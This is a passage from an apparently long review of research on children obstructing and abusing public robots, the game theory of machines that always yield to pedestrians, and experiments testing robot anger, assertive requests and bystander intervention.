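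An imaginary case illustrates the model. A seven-year-old boy walking through the mall notices two girls standing around a robot and goes over to look. The first influence is the presence of other children, which, in the larger sample, was associated with a new child approaching. The boy has done nothing wrong, so the robot can greet him and answer his questions in words suited to a child, and a parent only needs to stay within sight.

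When the robot tries to leave, one of the girls jumps in front of it and calls it stupid. The boy laughs and does the same. Mild abuse by another child is the second influence. The best time to intervene is a few seconds earlier, when only the girl is misbehaving. Nishiwaki and colleagues pass on Yamada's advice to prevent the first abusive act by a single child, because abuse is very hard to stop once it has escalated and many children have joined. While the girl is the only one blocking it, the robot could ask her once to let it through. If she stays, it could stop reacting and alert staff, instead of asking again or turning round for her.

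No one comes, and the girl slaps the robot's arm. The third influence is physical abuse by another child, so the boy slaps it too. Children are now on several sides of the robot, and it could knock one over if it drove away. It should hold still while a remote operator speaks through it or sends someone.

Then a friend grabs the robot with the boy, and others cheer them on. Acting together is the fourth influence and encouragement is the fifth. The boy starts kicking as hard as he can. By then the robot can't do anything useful by itself, and an adult has to separate the children from it. Eventually the boy gets bored and leaves, which is how all nine real cases ended.

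All five influences were associated with the children's behaviour in the way the model predicts, but these are correlations. Children who arrive together are often friends with similar tastes, so two of them might have hit the robot even if neither had seen the other do it. A robot that gets stuck and repeats itself may also attract a crowd and provoke several children independently. Copying is still plausible, and it fits what the children said about peer pressure.

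An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers can hardly ask a child to kick a robot in front of others to see who copies, but they could vary how attendants respond. A mall could randomly choose the afternoons on which an attendant steps in at the first deliberate block, have the attendant wait for physical contact on the others, and compare how many children go on to hit the robot. The interventions in the boy's story are sensible guesses based on the order of the stages, and this trial would test the most important one.

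### Telling curiosity from abuse

The interview team defined abuse as offences against the robot's role or its human-like characteristics "that are frequently repeated". A robot can detect repetition, and this definition excludes a child who stands in front of the robot once to see whether it stops. Nishiwaki and colleagues similarly distinguish a one-off test from long, persistent hindering. But children also repeat actions to find things out, as when a toddler drops a spoon ten times, so repetition alone does not show abuse.

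The type of contact alone also doesn't show whether a robot should object. The list of serious abuse includes bending a robot's arm, alongside kicking, but a child might bend the arm to see how the elbow works, much as visitors to the church put their hands on the talking head. Detecting the child's motive wouldn't be enough either, since most of the abusers gave curiosity or enjoyment as their reason, and curious children can do real damage.

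*Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) describes a field study in which four small LEGO robots intended for play stood in a public area for four days. The robots were active 61,078 times. Exploration made up 68.4% of the play that the researchers classified by cognitive type. They also recorded 78 events that were not play, including about 42 conversations and about 18 cases of children watching others. Parents and other guardians agreed only weakly that the robot had broken the ice between children who did not know each other, and that result was not statistically significant.

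Toys are made to be set off again and again, but children who repeatedly triggered a delivery robot's obstacle sensor would stop somebody's lunch from arriving. The children might be in the same mood in both cases. It should therefore be obvious that a working robot has a job to do, and its operator should expect children to treat it as a toy if it looks and reacts like one.

A robot that isn't in a hurry could also respond to a child's curiosity. It could stop for half a minute, answer a question or wave, and then announce that it has to get back to work. A child who then moves aside was probably just curious, and one who keeps blocking the robot has at least had a clear, friendly warning. No one in the mall research tried this, though it would be easy to test. It could backfire by attracting more children, whose presence is the first of the five influences.

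### Parents, staff and the risk of injury

Abuse was concentrated where adults were absent, so adult supervision is the obvious remedy. Nishiwaki and colleagues object that paying somebody to watch the robot would often defeat the purpose of having one. That is a good argument against hiring a full-time minder, but a weaker one against using staff who are already there. A mall could route its robot past the information desk after school and alert the nearest guard when two or more children have blocked it twice. The alert needs only the robot's location, so the mall would not have to store pictures of children who cannot properly consent to being recorded.

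Parents are better placed than a robot to explain what is wrong with kicking it. Nomura's *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction* (2023) treats both problems as possible harms to children and proposes ways for adults and society to protect them. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) warns that abusing a robot may hinder a child's moral development. Darling compares the children in the mall with those in research on cruelty to animals, and suggests that people may learn empathy for other beings as they grow up.

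It is reasonable to worry that hitting robots could lead children to mistreat people or animals, especially when a child believes the robot is in pain and keeps hitting it. But robots differ from animals, which do suffer, and the mall studies did not follow the children afterwards to see whether they treated classmates or pets any worse. Even if there is no long-term harm, a parent has good reason to step in because other people want to use the corridor, the robot belongs to somebody, and, as Nishiwaki and colleagues point out, the abuse sets a bad example for the children watching.

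The most immediate danger is that children will get hurt. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that a robot can fall on someone who pushes it hard enough. A child who bends a robot's joints for fun can get pinched fingers, particularly if a motor pushes back. A robot that backs away from one child may also hit a smaller one behind it. A robot for use around children therefore needs a low centre of gravity, covered joints and arms that go slack when someone grabs them, however it is designed to respond to abuse. These precautions also protect children who touch the robot without meaning any harm.

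The escape rule also has to account for children's safety. The mall system was designed to leave before abuse began, but children may already be standing next to the robot when it tries to leave. It can drive off safely only if its path is clear. Once children are touching it or have surrounded it, it should stop and call for help, even if it gets hit more as a result, because injuring a child is worse than damaging the robot.

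### How far the findings apply elsewhere

The mall research all comes from Japan, from a small network of researchers who share staff and material. For example, Nishiwaki and colleagues showed videos from the Brščić study to members of their own lab when designing the robot's expressions of anger. Young children in Japan often go about without their parents, so unsupervised groups may have been more common than they would be in an American or British mall. The same robot might be abused much less where children that age are nearly always with an adult, though abuse could still occur under the same conditions.

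Age matters too, but adults also mistreat robots. The cookie thieves in *Too good to be true* were university-age adults, though 388 other people ignored the robot. Adults also seem to have destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers. An escape rule triggered by short people would not have protected either robot.

Newer robots may get a different reception. Sota's visitors in Osaka included many preschool children, but only a few users of any age were abusive. Children may have grown used to robots, or a robot with a language model may hold their interest in better ways. There may equally have been little abuse because the experimenter stood nearby, many of the children were with their families, and Sota stayed in one place, so children had no path to block. Children might even enjoy abusing a robot that can improvise more than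 they enjoyed abusing Robovie 2, because it would respond differently each time. Finding out would require putting a talking, mobile robot back in the corridors where children play without their parents, with staff close enough to step in.

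## Game theory of machines that always give way

Robovie 2 turned round whenever the children in the mall refused to let it pass, so they faced no penalty for blocking it. Any machine that always gives way has this weakness once people know it will give way. Game theory can show why, and how large a penalty would have to be to change what people do.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A similar game occurs on a pavement when a person and a robot reach a narrow gap at the same moment. Each can go or yield. Whoever yields loses 1 unit of time, and whoever goes first loses nothing. If both go, they collide and each loses C. The table shows these losses, so lower numbers are better.

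| | Robot yields | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | Person 1, robot 1 | Person 1, robot 0 |
| Person goes | Person 0, robot 1 | Person C, robot C |

Suppose the robot goes with probability q. A person who yields always loses 1. A person who goes loses C if the robot goes too and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of qC. Going is better when qC is below 1, yielding is better when it is above 1, and the two are equally good when q = 1/C. The same calculation applies to the robot, so if both sides go with probability 1/C, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Game theorists call this a mixed Nash equilibrium because both sides choose at random.

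If C is 100, each side goes in 1% of encounters. They collide in 1% of 1%, or one encounter in 10,000. In about 2% of encounters exactly one of them goes, and in the other 98% both hold back.

Now suppose that the robot never goes. Then q is 0, and the person loses nothing by going but still loses 1 by yielding, so the person should always go. Even raising C to a million wouldn't deter a person who is certain that the robot will yield, because C is multiplied by zero.

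Always giving way works well in a single encounter, because the person loses 0 and the robot loses 1, whereas in the mixed equilibrium each loses 1 on average. But a robot that has to cross a stream of 60 people takes that loss 60 times, and if the stream never ends, it never gets across. This is the freezing robot problem, a name that *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) credits to Trautman and Krause. A robot can also freeze when nobody is taking advantage of it, because its software rates every route through the crowd as too risky.

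### Millard-Ball's argument about pedestrians

The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would treat self-driving vehicles. A shorter account, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), starts from the fact that pedestrians today usually wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

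In the table's terms, careless drivers unintentionally supply the threat. If one driver in 50 fails to stop and C is 100, a pedestrian who steps out loses 2 on average, so it is better to wait. A self-driving car that reliably stops removes this risk. Millard-Ball argues that people can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has enough distance to see them and brake. They even gain by acting unpredictably, since a step into the road may be enough to slow the car.

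The argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that they may not be able to while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road. A few human drivers could then deter pedestrians from stepping in front of any car. Suppose that one car in ten has a human driver, that one in 50 of these drivers fails to stop, and that pedestrians can't tell the cars apart. The chance that a given car fails to stop is 0.2%. With C at 100, the average loss from crossing is only 0.2, so pedestrians should cross. With C at 10,000, which is more realistic for a fast car, the average loss is 20, so they should wait.

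Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Cities may put up fences and fine people who step into the road. Or people may keep driving themselves, because a human driver still wins at chicken and gets there sooner. Millard-Ball told the mapping company HERE that the model is "certainly not a prediction" (*Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*). He also sees the first future as an opportunity to build streets around walking, so pedestrians may benefit from behaviour that a car's owner calls exploitation.

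### Sequential chicken

People walking towards each other adjust their pace several times, but ordinary chicken allows only one decision. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) turns it into a series of decisions, called sequential chicken. Two players approach the same point along straight paths made of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't steer, stop, wave or sound a horn, so each player's position is the only clue to what that player intends.

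Suppose X and Y are both four squares from the crossing point. If Y goes fast and X goes slow, Y is two squares away and X is three, so Y passes first. If both go slow, they are still level, at three squares. If both go fast, they are level at two squares, with less room to settle who goes first.

To solve the game, write v(y, x) for the outcome each player can expect when Y is y squares away and X is x squares away. It is the equilibrium value of a small game of chicken whose four results are themselves later positions:

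| | X slow | X fast |
|---|---|---|
| Y slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Y fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The calculation starts at the end, when one player has crossed or both have crashed, and works backwards. While the players remain level, the best strategy is to yield with a probability that starts low and rises towards one half as they get closer. The chance that at least one player has yielded keeps growing but never reaches 100%. Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only signal, optimal behaviour must include some chance of a collision.

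That conclusion depends on treating the two sides alike. Chicken also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always goes, the other always yields, and they never collide. In Millard-Ball's model, local social norms determine which equilibrium people reach. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, explain that solving sequential chicken instead means discarding lopsided equilibria where possible and looking for one that two strangers could reach without communicating. Traffic lights, priority signs and simple gestures exist so that people don't have to coordinate without communicating. Fox and colleagues themselves suggest that other forms of signalling could reduce the risk of collision.

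### What people did in the experiments

The model needs an estimate of how people weigh lost time against a crash. Camara, Romano and colleagues had eight pairs of people play sequential chicken as a board game for *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Players seemed to care about speed and hardly at all about crashing. They crashed more often when the winner got two chocolates, the other player got one, and neither got any after a crash. These prizes help to explain the result, because coming second meant one chocolate fewer than winning and crashing meant two fewer, so C was only 2.

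Camara, Cosar and colleagues then moved the game onto a floor marked with squares, where nine pairs of university staff and students walked towards each other. In the best-fitting model, a crash was no worse than losing two-thirds of a turn. About 11% of moves departed from the model's optimal play, which the researchers consider a good fit. They think the penalty for a crash is unrealistically low, because the players were in a safe laboratory and may have seen the game as a race.

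People were more careful in virtual reality. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Camara, Dickinson and Fox had participants cross a virtual road in front of a car that played sequential chicken. Participants crossed first in 6 of 55 encounters in one experiment and 12 of 130 in another. A third experiment used a smaller vehicle in a park, and participants crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters. The researchers attribute the difference to speed, since the small vehicle slowed to 4 km/h while the car never dropped below 15 km/h.

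Researchers in one virtual reality study estimated that avoiding a crash was worth 330 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, or only 6.6 seconds, although they concede that the data can't rule out a much higher value. In another virtual reality study, Merat, Camara and colleagues put the ratio at about 8. Estimates this unstable are a poor basis for programming a vehicle to weigh people's safety against its own delay.

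The first test with a real vehicle came in April 2026. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small self-driving car. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match. The researchers hid pedestrians from the car's obstacle avoidance so that it would play chicken. A passenger could stop the car by letting go of a handle.

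The closer people got to the crossing point, the more likely they were to have yielded, as the model predicts. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but we can infer little from this about who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept the contest even by starting the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. The model fit best when a crash counted as a loss of just 3 seconds, although the researchers had programmed the car to count it as 100.

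The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they were deliberately testing the passenger, and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the car. This is a small but direct example of people taking advantage of a guaranteed stop. Otherwise the experiments provide little evidence about exploitation, because none of them included a machine that always gave way. In the virtual reality study, participants didn't know that the car was autonomous.

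### Replacing the collision with a milder cost

Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical. They point out that the mathematics still holds if the vehicle imposes a smaller penalty more often. Horns and jets of water are under debate, but Camara and Fox chose to study intrusion into personal space. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones, including a personal zone between 0.45 and 1.2 metres away. A vehicle that comes uncomfortably close, without touching people, could discourage them from pushing in front of it.

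Whether such a penalty deters people depends on its size and how often the machine applies it. If the machine applies a harmless penalty P with probability r whenever somebody pushes in, that person loses rP on average. Somebody who waits still loses 1, as in the earlier example, so the penalty deters only if rP is greater than 1. If P is 5, meaning that the penalty is as unpleasant as waiting five times, the machine has to apply it more than 20% of the time. If P is 0.5, even applying it every time would not be enough.

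Someone who enjoys the machine's reaction, as many of the children in the mall did, needs a stronger deterrent. If the enjoyment of pushing in is worth 2, the expected penalty rP has to exceed 3, so a penalty of 5 works only if the machine applies it more than 60% of the time. If the enjoyment is worth 4 or more, a penalty of 5 never works. If the person enjoys the penalty itself, as a child may enjoy a horn, applying it more often makes matters worse.

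These calculations assume that people know what the machine will do. Most encounters with a public robot are one-offs, so many people would learn about the penalty only when they received it, too late for it to deter them.

Intruding on personal space isn't entirely harmless either. Suppose a cart one metre wide is moving at 2 metres per second towards someone who needs a second to react and walks at 1 metre per second. Under Camara and Fox's formulas, that person can get clear only if the cart is at least 4 metres away. If the cart takes half a second to react, it needs about 1.3 metres to stop. Between those distances, in what Camara and Fox call the trust zone, the person depends entirely on the cart to brake. A vehicle that deliberately enters this zone is safe only as long as its brakes and sensors work.

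Nobody has yet tested whether the idea works. Soni and Fox suggest that discomfort at being close to the car could explain why their participants yielded even though a crash would have done little harm. But their model counts a near miss and a collision as the same event, so it can't separate the effect of that discomfort from the effect of a possible crash.

### Objections

Many people would object to a machine threatening the public, even mildly, and Camara and Fox take this objection seriously. They find almost no precedent for engineers designing a system to harm members of the public on purpose, and they warn that the law might treat a programmed collision as premeditated. They reply that milder penalties avoid this extreme, and that human drivers already intimidate pedestrians. But drivers who do so are behaving badly, so robots shouldn't copy them. The penalty would also fall on people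 who never meant to push in, such as a blind pedestrian who hasn't noticed the robot.

An operator can change people's payoffs without threats by shortening their wait, for example with a robot that gets through a gap in two seconds rather than ten. If waiting lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1, the penalty for not waiting only has to average more than 0.2, and a disapproving look from somebody in the queue may be enough. Robots on pavements can also often steer round people, which sequential chicken doesn't allow.

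Children are another difficulty for game theory, because they don't calculate expected consequences. Game theorists can answer that no one has to, since people tend to repeat what they get away with. This explains how a child could learn to exploit a robot that always stops. It is a poor argument for trying to deter the child, who would have to experience the penalty to learn from it and may badly misjudge the danger. The machine should still stop every time around children.

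Most people also cooperate out of habit. On English pavements, people made way for delivery robots that would have stopped for them anyway. The model leaves this out, but habits can change, and a few exploiters may be enough to cause trouble in a crowd. If a robot meets 300 people an hour and 1% push in, it has to stop three times an hour and runs slightly late. If 20% do, it has to stop once a minute and makes almost no progress.

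Repeated encounters and social norms also change the payoffs, though not always in the machine's favour. People who see a robot every day can learn that it always stops. They can also settle into taking turns with it, in which case each side loses half a unit per encounter on average, compared with 1 unit in the mixed equilibrium. A robot can't easily penalise someone who never takes a turn at waiting, because it would have to recognise that person again. Camara and Fox note that building a model of each pedestrian would require consent under data protection law.

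### Checks in real traffic

The best check so far comes from driverless minibuses that ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, and stopped for anyone in front of them. Camara, Romano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that once local people had learned this, pedestrians and drivers of other vehicles regularly took advantage of the minibuses, sometimes just for fun. Camara, Dickinson and Fox later wrote that people deliberately stepped into a minibus's path about once every three hours.

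The detailed video count is even lower. In about 23 hours of film, observers found somebody testing the vehicle in only five of 516 interactions, or once every four to five hours. They filmed roughly four months after each service began, so residents had had time to learn how the minibus behaved. In 37 interactions people stopped to let it pass, and in Trikala they did this unusually often at zebra crossings, where they should have had priority. In another 186, someone crossed ahead of the minibus, but many of these people might have done the same in front of a human driver. Without a comparison with ordinary buses, nobody can tell how many were taking advantage.

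Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (*How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, 2021) observed other road users in Norway overtaking automated shuttles dangerously or failing to give way to them. This is closer to what Millard-Ball describes. However, the shuttles also stopped abruptly and unexpectedly, and impatience with these stops may explain some of the overtaking. People have also blocked robotaxis, but those who do so in protest aren't trying to save time, so their behavior doesn't confirm the model.

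Surveys and simulations give different results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in which 493 people in Australia were more willing to take a risky crossing in front of a self-driving vehicle than in front of one with a driver. It also describes a virtual reality experiment in Versailles in which 60 participants hesitated and took longer to cross in front of a self-driving vehicle. What people say they would do may therefore be a poor guide to what they do when a vehicle approaches. In another controlled study, *Vehicle pedestrian interactions at uncontrolled locations* (2022), pedestrians were also less likely to cross in front of the self-driving vehicle, apparently because of how it moved.

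The most recent figures, from May 2026, are also inconsistent with the prediction. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians yielded in 46% of near-collisions with autonomous vehicles and 37% of those with human-driven ones. But a machine-learning model generated these events, so they are weaker evidence than the minibus film.

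Millard-Ball's larger claims about cities are untested because they concern places where most cars drive themselves. On current evidence, operators have little reason to build threats into their machines. An operator can record how often people push in and how much time each machine loses. If the delays become serious, the operator can try a quieter route or a different hour before considering penalising anyone.

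## Controlled experiments on stopping obstruction and abuse

Instead of threatening people, a robot can show anger, ask more firmly to get past, or react to abuse in a way that prompts witnesses to step in. Designers can also give it a body that people are reluctant to hurt. Researchers have tested all of these remedies in experiments, mostly in laboratories and online. Many participants were cooperative adults, who are not the people most likely to abuse a robot.

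### A robot that shows anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues wanted to discourage a single child from blocking a robot before others joined in. They used Robovie 2, the type of robot that children had abused in the Osaka mall, and gave it an anger score from 0 to 100. The score rises by 2 points per second while someone blocks the robot and falls by 0.5 points per second while nobody does. Below 65, the robot only asks people to move. It shows mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95.

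A calm robot therefore shows its first irritated reaction after a child has stood in front of it for 32.5 seconds, and the full display after 47.5 seconds. If the child walks away when the score is at 100, the robot displays strong anger for about another 10 seconds and mild anger for about a minute after that. It takes 200 seconds to calm down completely.

Short blocks add up because the score rises four times as fast as it falls. If a child repeatedly blocks the robot for 20 seconds and then leaves it alone for 20 seconds, the score reaches 40 in the first block, 70 in the second and 100 in the third. But the score doesn't depend on who is in the way. If four shoppers stood in front of the robot for ten seconds each, one right after another, the score would be close to 80, and a fifth person would meet an irritated robot without having done anything wrong. A robot in a busy corridor would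 need a separate score for each person.

After watching the mall videos, ten members of the laboratory said how they would react in the robot's place. Colleagues then acted out the three styles that emerged.

| Style | Movement | Voice | Typical words | Children who called it scary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm gestures | Unchanged | "Please, move aside" | 0 of 23 |
| Furious | Turns left and right, swings an arm as if shaking someone off | Louder, faster, higher | "Get out of the way, now!" | 9 of 23 |
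| Quiet | Looks down, moves an arm as if swinging a fist | Louder, lower | "I am really getting angry, do not bother me!" | 5 of 23 |
| Scolding | Points as if giving a lecture | Slightly louder | A long remark about how bullied people feel | 7 of 23 |

In an online survey, 112 adults watched a video of each version and rated all three angry robots as angrier than the calm one. They also thought the furious and quiet robots were less intelligent than the other two. The researchers had given the scolding robot words that were a little too hard for children, because earlier work suggested that people are less likely to abuse a robot that seems clever.

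The main experiment involved 23 children aged seven to nine. Between rounds of arithmetic, each child spent four six-minute breaks in a room where the robot was driving back and forth. It showed a different style each time and wore a different hat and name tag, so that it would seem to be a different robot. An adult helper stood in its way, then asked the child to try. Once the child had seen its reactions, including strong anger, the helper sat in a corner and said the child could do as they liked. If the child was not interacting with the robot after three or five minutes, the helper encouraged them to go back to it. The researchers counted only obstructions while the helper was sitting down.

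Children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, or 37% less often. Neither the quiet nor the scolding robot differed significantly from the calm one. The total time children spent blocking the robot did not change significantly with any style, partly because a few children kept going for a very long time whatever the robot did. For a delivery company, the total delay matters more than the number of blocks.

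The F value published for the overall difference between the four styles appears to be a misprint. The paper reports F = 12.696 and p = .013, but an F value (the variation between conditions relative to the remaining variation) that high would put p far below .001. The reported effect size, Cohen's f = .42, implies an F of about 3.9 (.42² × 66/3, where 66 and 3 are the test's degrees of freedom), which does match p = .013. The direct comparison between the calm and furious robots has its own p value of .011, so the main finding doesn't depend on that F value.

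The furious and scolding robots did not differ significantly from each other, and an experiment with 23 children could easily miss a moderate effect, so the results don't show that fury works and scolding doesn't. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary. But almost as many children called the scolding robot scary, so this can only be part of the explanation.

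The robot's anger also attracted some children. Thirteen said the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them, and one explained, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say." Another child lay down in front of the robot and pretended to sleep. By contrast, four children blocked the robots for less than ten seconds in total across all four breaks, and children like these would probably never bother a robot in a mall.

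The helper is the main reason to doubt that the result would hold elsewhere. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment resembles Albert Bandura's Bobo doll experiments, in which children copied adults they had seen attacking a doll. They reply that children in the mall also copied others, and that most participants ignored the helper once left alone. This is a fair defence of how the obstruction began, but a child who blocks a robot because an adult suggested it may give up more easily than one who is showing off to friends.

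Researchers tested the escape rule in a real mall, but no one has tested the three styles of anger that way. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention early tour-guide robots that made angry faces at people who kept blocking them, but they report no measurements of whether this worked.

### Whether a robot should show anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues leave this question open. Their main argument for anger is that it may prevent serious abuse of robots, because such abuse could make people less sensitive to cruelty towards humans. They think a limited display of anger might be acceptable in a school, where bullying can be a serious problem, if parents and teachers agree. They also point out that people accept anger from a dog that someone keeps poking, and that designers already give robots other artificial emotions.

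They also consider the opposing view that a robot should never frighten people, even if nothing else stops the abuse. People who hold this view could teach others not to abuse robots, much as parents teach children not to mistreat animals, or could support a legal ban on violence against robots. A robot that shows anger is meant to correct someone's moral behaviour, so somebody also has to decide when it may do so and take responsibility if a child is badly frightened.

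The comparison with a dog is limited because a growl warns that the dog may bite, while a robot's shouting need not lead to anything. Children who discover this may stop taking the shouting seriously, since a penalty deters them only if it outweighs what they gain from blocking the robot. If the operator backs up the shouting with a real penalty, the robot is threatening the public.

People may also resent a robot that retaliates. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) showed participants 16 video clips of a human or a robot being abused, and they judged the abuse about equally immoral in both cases. But according to *TVNZ reports on our study on The Morality Of Abusing A Robot*, they judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a human who did, mainly because the robot's response seemed more abusive. People could apply the same double standard to a robot that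 answers abuse in an angry voice, although that is much milder than a blow.

Nishiwaki and colleagues made their robot act angry quickly to keep the experiment short. They say that in real use, the robot should first try other methods that might work, then show anger gradually, and only towards children who persistently ignore polite requests. Even that seems premature in a mall on the present evidence. The measured benefit is a reduction of fewer than two blocks per child over a few minutes, and nobody has measured how the shouting affects toddlers nearby.

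### Asking more firmly

Most people in a robot's way are not trying to provoke it. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) tested what a robot might say or do to get such people to move. It drew on research into human negotiation and persuasion, and reported two online studies, one set in a train station and the other in a kitchen.

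In the station study, 61 people, mostly students, imagined they were loading luggage into a locker and blocking a cleaner. They watched videos of three robots and a human cleaner approaching, then read what the cleaner did next and chose whether to move. Each participant saw five of fifteen strategies for getting people to move. In the mildest, the robot just waited. In others it gave a reason, apologised, thanked people in advance, joked that moving would bring good weather, or described itself as "just a poor cleaner". The harsher strategies included ordering people to "Step aside!", threatening to call security, repeating "Get out of the way!" three times, and driving forward until the robot touched the luggage.

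Every strategy except the command produced more compliance than silent waiting. Friendly strategies worked better than harsh ones, and participants also found them more acceptable, more trustworthy and less frightening. Two strategies used the attention of people nearby. When the robot promised to thank people aloud so that others would notice, 86% said they would move before finishing their own task. When it complained more and more loudly, only 41% said so, and 11% said they would not move at all. But participants found none of the strategies more acceptable than silent waiting, so a robot that speaks up may save time without improving how people feel about it.

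The kitchen study asked 93 people to imagine preparing for a party while a robot needed to vacuum. Commands and threats worked poorly here too, and about a third of the participants refused to comply with them. Nine people said they would respond to the harsh strategies by switching the robot off. The more power people thought the robot had, the less willing they were to move, which was the opposite of the station result. Babel and colleagues suggest that people feel in charge at home but may give way in public because they feel watched or in a weaker position. If so, some people in the station complied reluctantly.

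People who meet the same robot repeatedly may stop responding to its requests. In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people deal with a household robot six times over two online sessions. The robot made a polite appeal, gave a command or played down the size of its request, and it thanked some participants when they complied. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best, and it was the only combination that made participants about as willing to comply with the robot as with a member of their household. Participants' trust in the robot grew over time. The result is more useful for an office robot than for one that meets strangers once.

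In the largest of these experiments, *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 335 people watched first-person videos of a lift with room for either the viewer or a delivery robot. They imagined being in a hurry with heavy shopping, and anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

The researchers told some participants that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would let people go first, and told others that it was dominant and would not always do so. In the first trial, the robot made no request, and between 34% and 48% of each group let it go first. In the second trial, it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that the food was getting cold. Participants made their choice and then saw the robot wait or drive in. The table shows how many chose to let it go first after the request.

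| What people expected, and what the robot did | Polite appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it to wait, and it waited | 68% | 50% |
| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |
| Expected it to go first, and it did | 83% | 65% |

Compliance rose after a request in all six groups, though the rise was not statistically significant in the group with the lowest figure. The trial without a request always came first, so familiarity with the robot may explain some of the increase.

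Babel and colleagues compared the two wordings separately in each row and found no significant difference, but the appeal did better in all three, by an average of 71% to 57%. Nearly 170 people heard each wording, so a gap that size is unlikely to be chance, and politeness probably helped.

Averaged over both wordings, 74% of people who expected a dominant robot gave way, compared with 59% of those who expected a submissive one, a gap of 15 percentage points. This fits the game of chicken, in which people yield more readily if they believe the other side might not. Politeness made almost as much difference, at 14 points, so the table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people's expectations matter more than the robot's wording. The researchers also suggest that society may need to stop seeing service robots as inferior.

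A firmer robot also has drawbacks. Participants who wanted the lift but saw the robot take it reported much more anger and resistance than those who had agreed to wait. Babel and colleagues worry about older people and others who cannot stand for long, and suggest that anyone should be able to refuse a robot's request without suffering for it. A robot in a real building could ask once, give its reason and take the next lift if the person refuses.

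None of these requests was tested in a real standoff. Babel and colleagues say they ran the lift study online partly because participants in a real building could have interfered with the robot as it drove in, but an operator would need to know about that behaviour. They also describe an earlier experiment by Thomas and Vaughan in which a small robot used only its movements to claim its turn at a doorway. People respected its right of way about half the time, and some wanted it to ask aloud.

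Delivery robots in Seoul ask people aloud to make way, and people consistently did, but nobody compared the spoken request with silence or a blunter request. Polite wording is a sensible default for people who are in the way by accident. But it failed with the children in the Osaka mall, and the lift study gives no reason to expect it to stop anyone else who enjoys blocking the robot.

### Getting witnesses to step in

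Bystanders might stop an abuser when a robot can't. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 48 adults at an American university. Each participant sat at a table with Cozmo, a small toy robot, and a man who was secretly working for the researchers. The two people took turns matching Braille symbols to letters. Whenever the man made one of his scripted mistakes, he mistreated the robot, starting with remarks such as "stupid toy" and escalating to lifting it up, pushing its head down, shaking it and finally knocking it over.

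The robot looked happy or sad about the answers of half the participants and ignored the other half. When it was abused, the robot either did nothing, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad and later angry.

Forty-five of the 48 participants set the robot upright after the man knocked it over, 38 in front of him and seven after he had left the room. Twenty-seven (56%) said something that discouraged the abuse, usually a casual comment or a question about why he was angry. Only two hinted that he should stop, and nobody directly told him to.

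People's accounts of what they had done also often differed from what the researchers saw. Of the 27 who said they had intervened, 10 had done nothing that the researchers could see, except perhaps set the robot upright. Of the 21 who said they had not intervened, 9 had made a discouraging comment. More people said they had intervened with the friendlier robot (17 of 24) than with the indifferent one (10 of 24), but more people moved the indifferent robot out of the man's reach (12 of 24, compared with 4 of 24). A survey alone would have given the wrong impression of how much the friendlier robot helped.

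Participants were more distressed when the robot responded to abuse by shutting down than when it acted sad and angry, with average ratings of 5.71 and 4.46 on a seven-point scale. But Tan and colleagues found that the robot's response had no significant effect on how many people stepped in. Five people complained that the sad and angry robot was annoying, and the researchers suggest that its anger may have made it look able to defend itself.

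In a second experiment, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, Joe Connolly and colleagues at Yale had participants build structures out of blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as another participant. When a yellow Cozmo made mistakes, the researcher called it stupid, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. In one condition the other two robots ignored this, and in the other they turned towards the yellow robot and looked sad.

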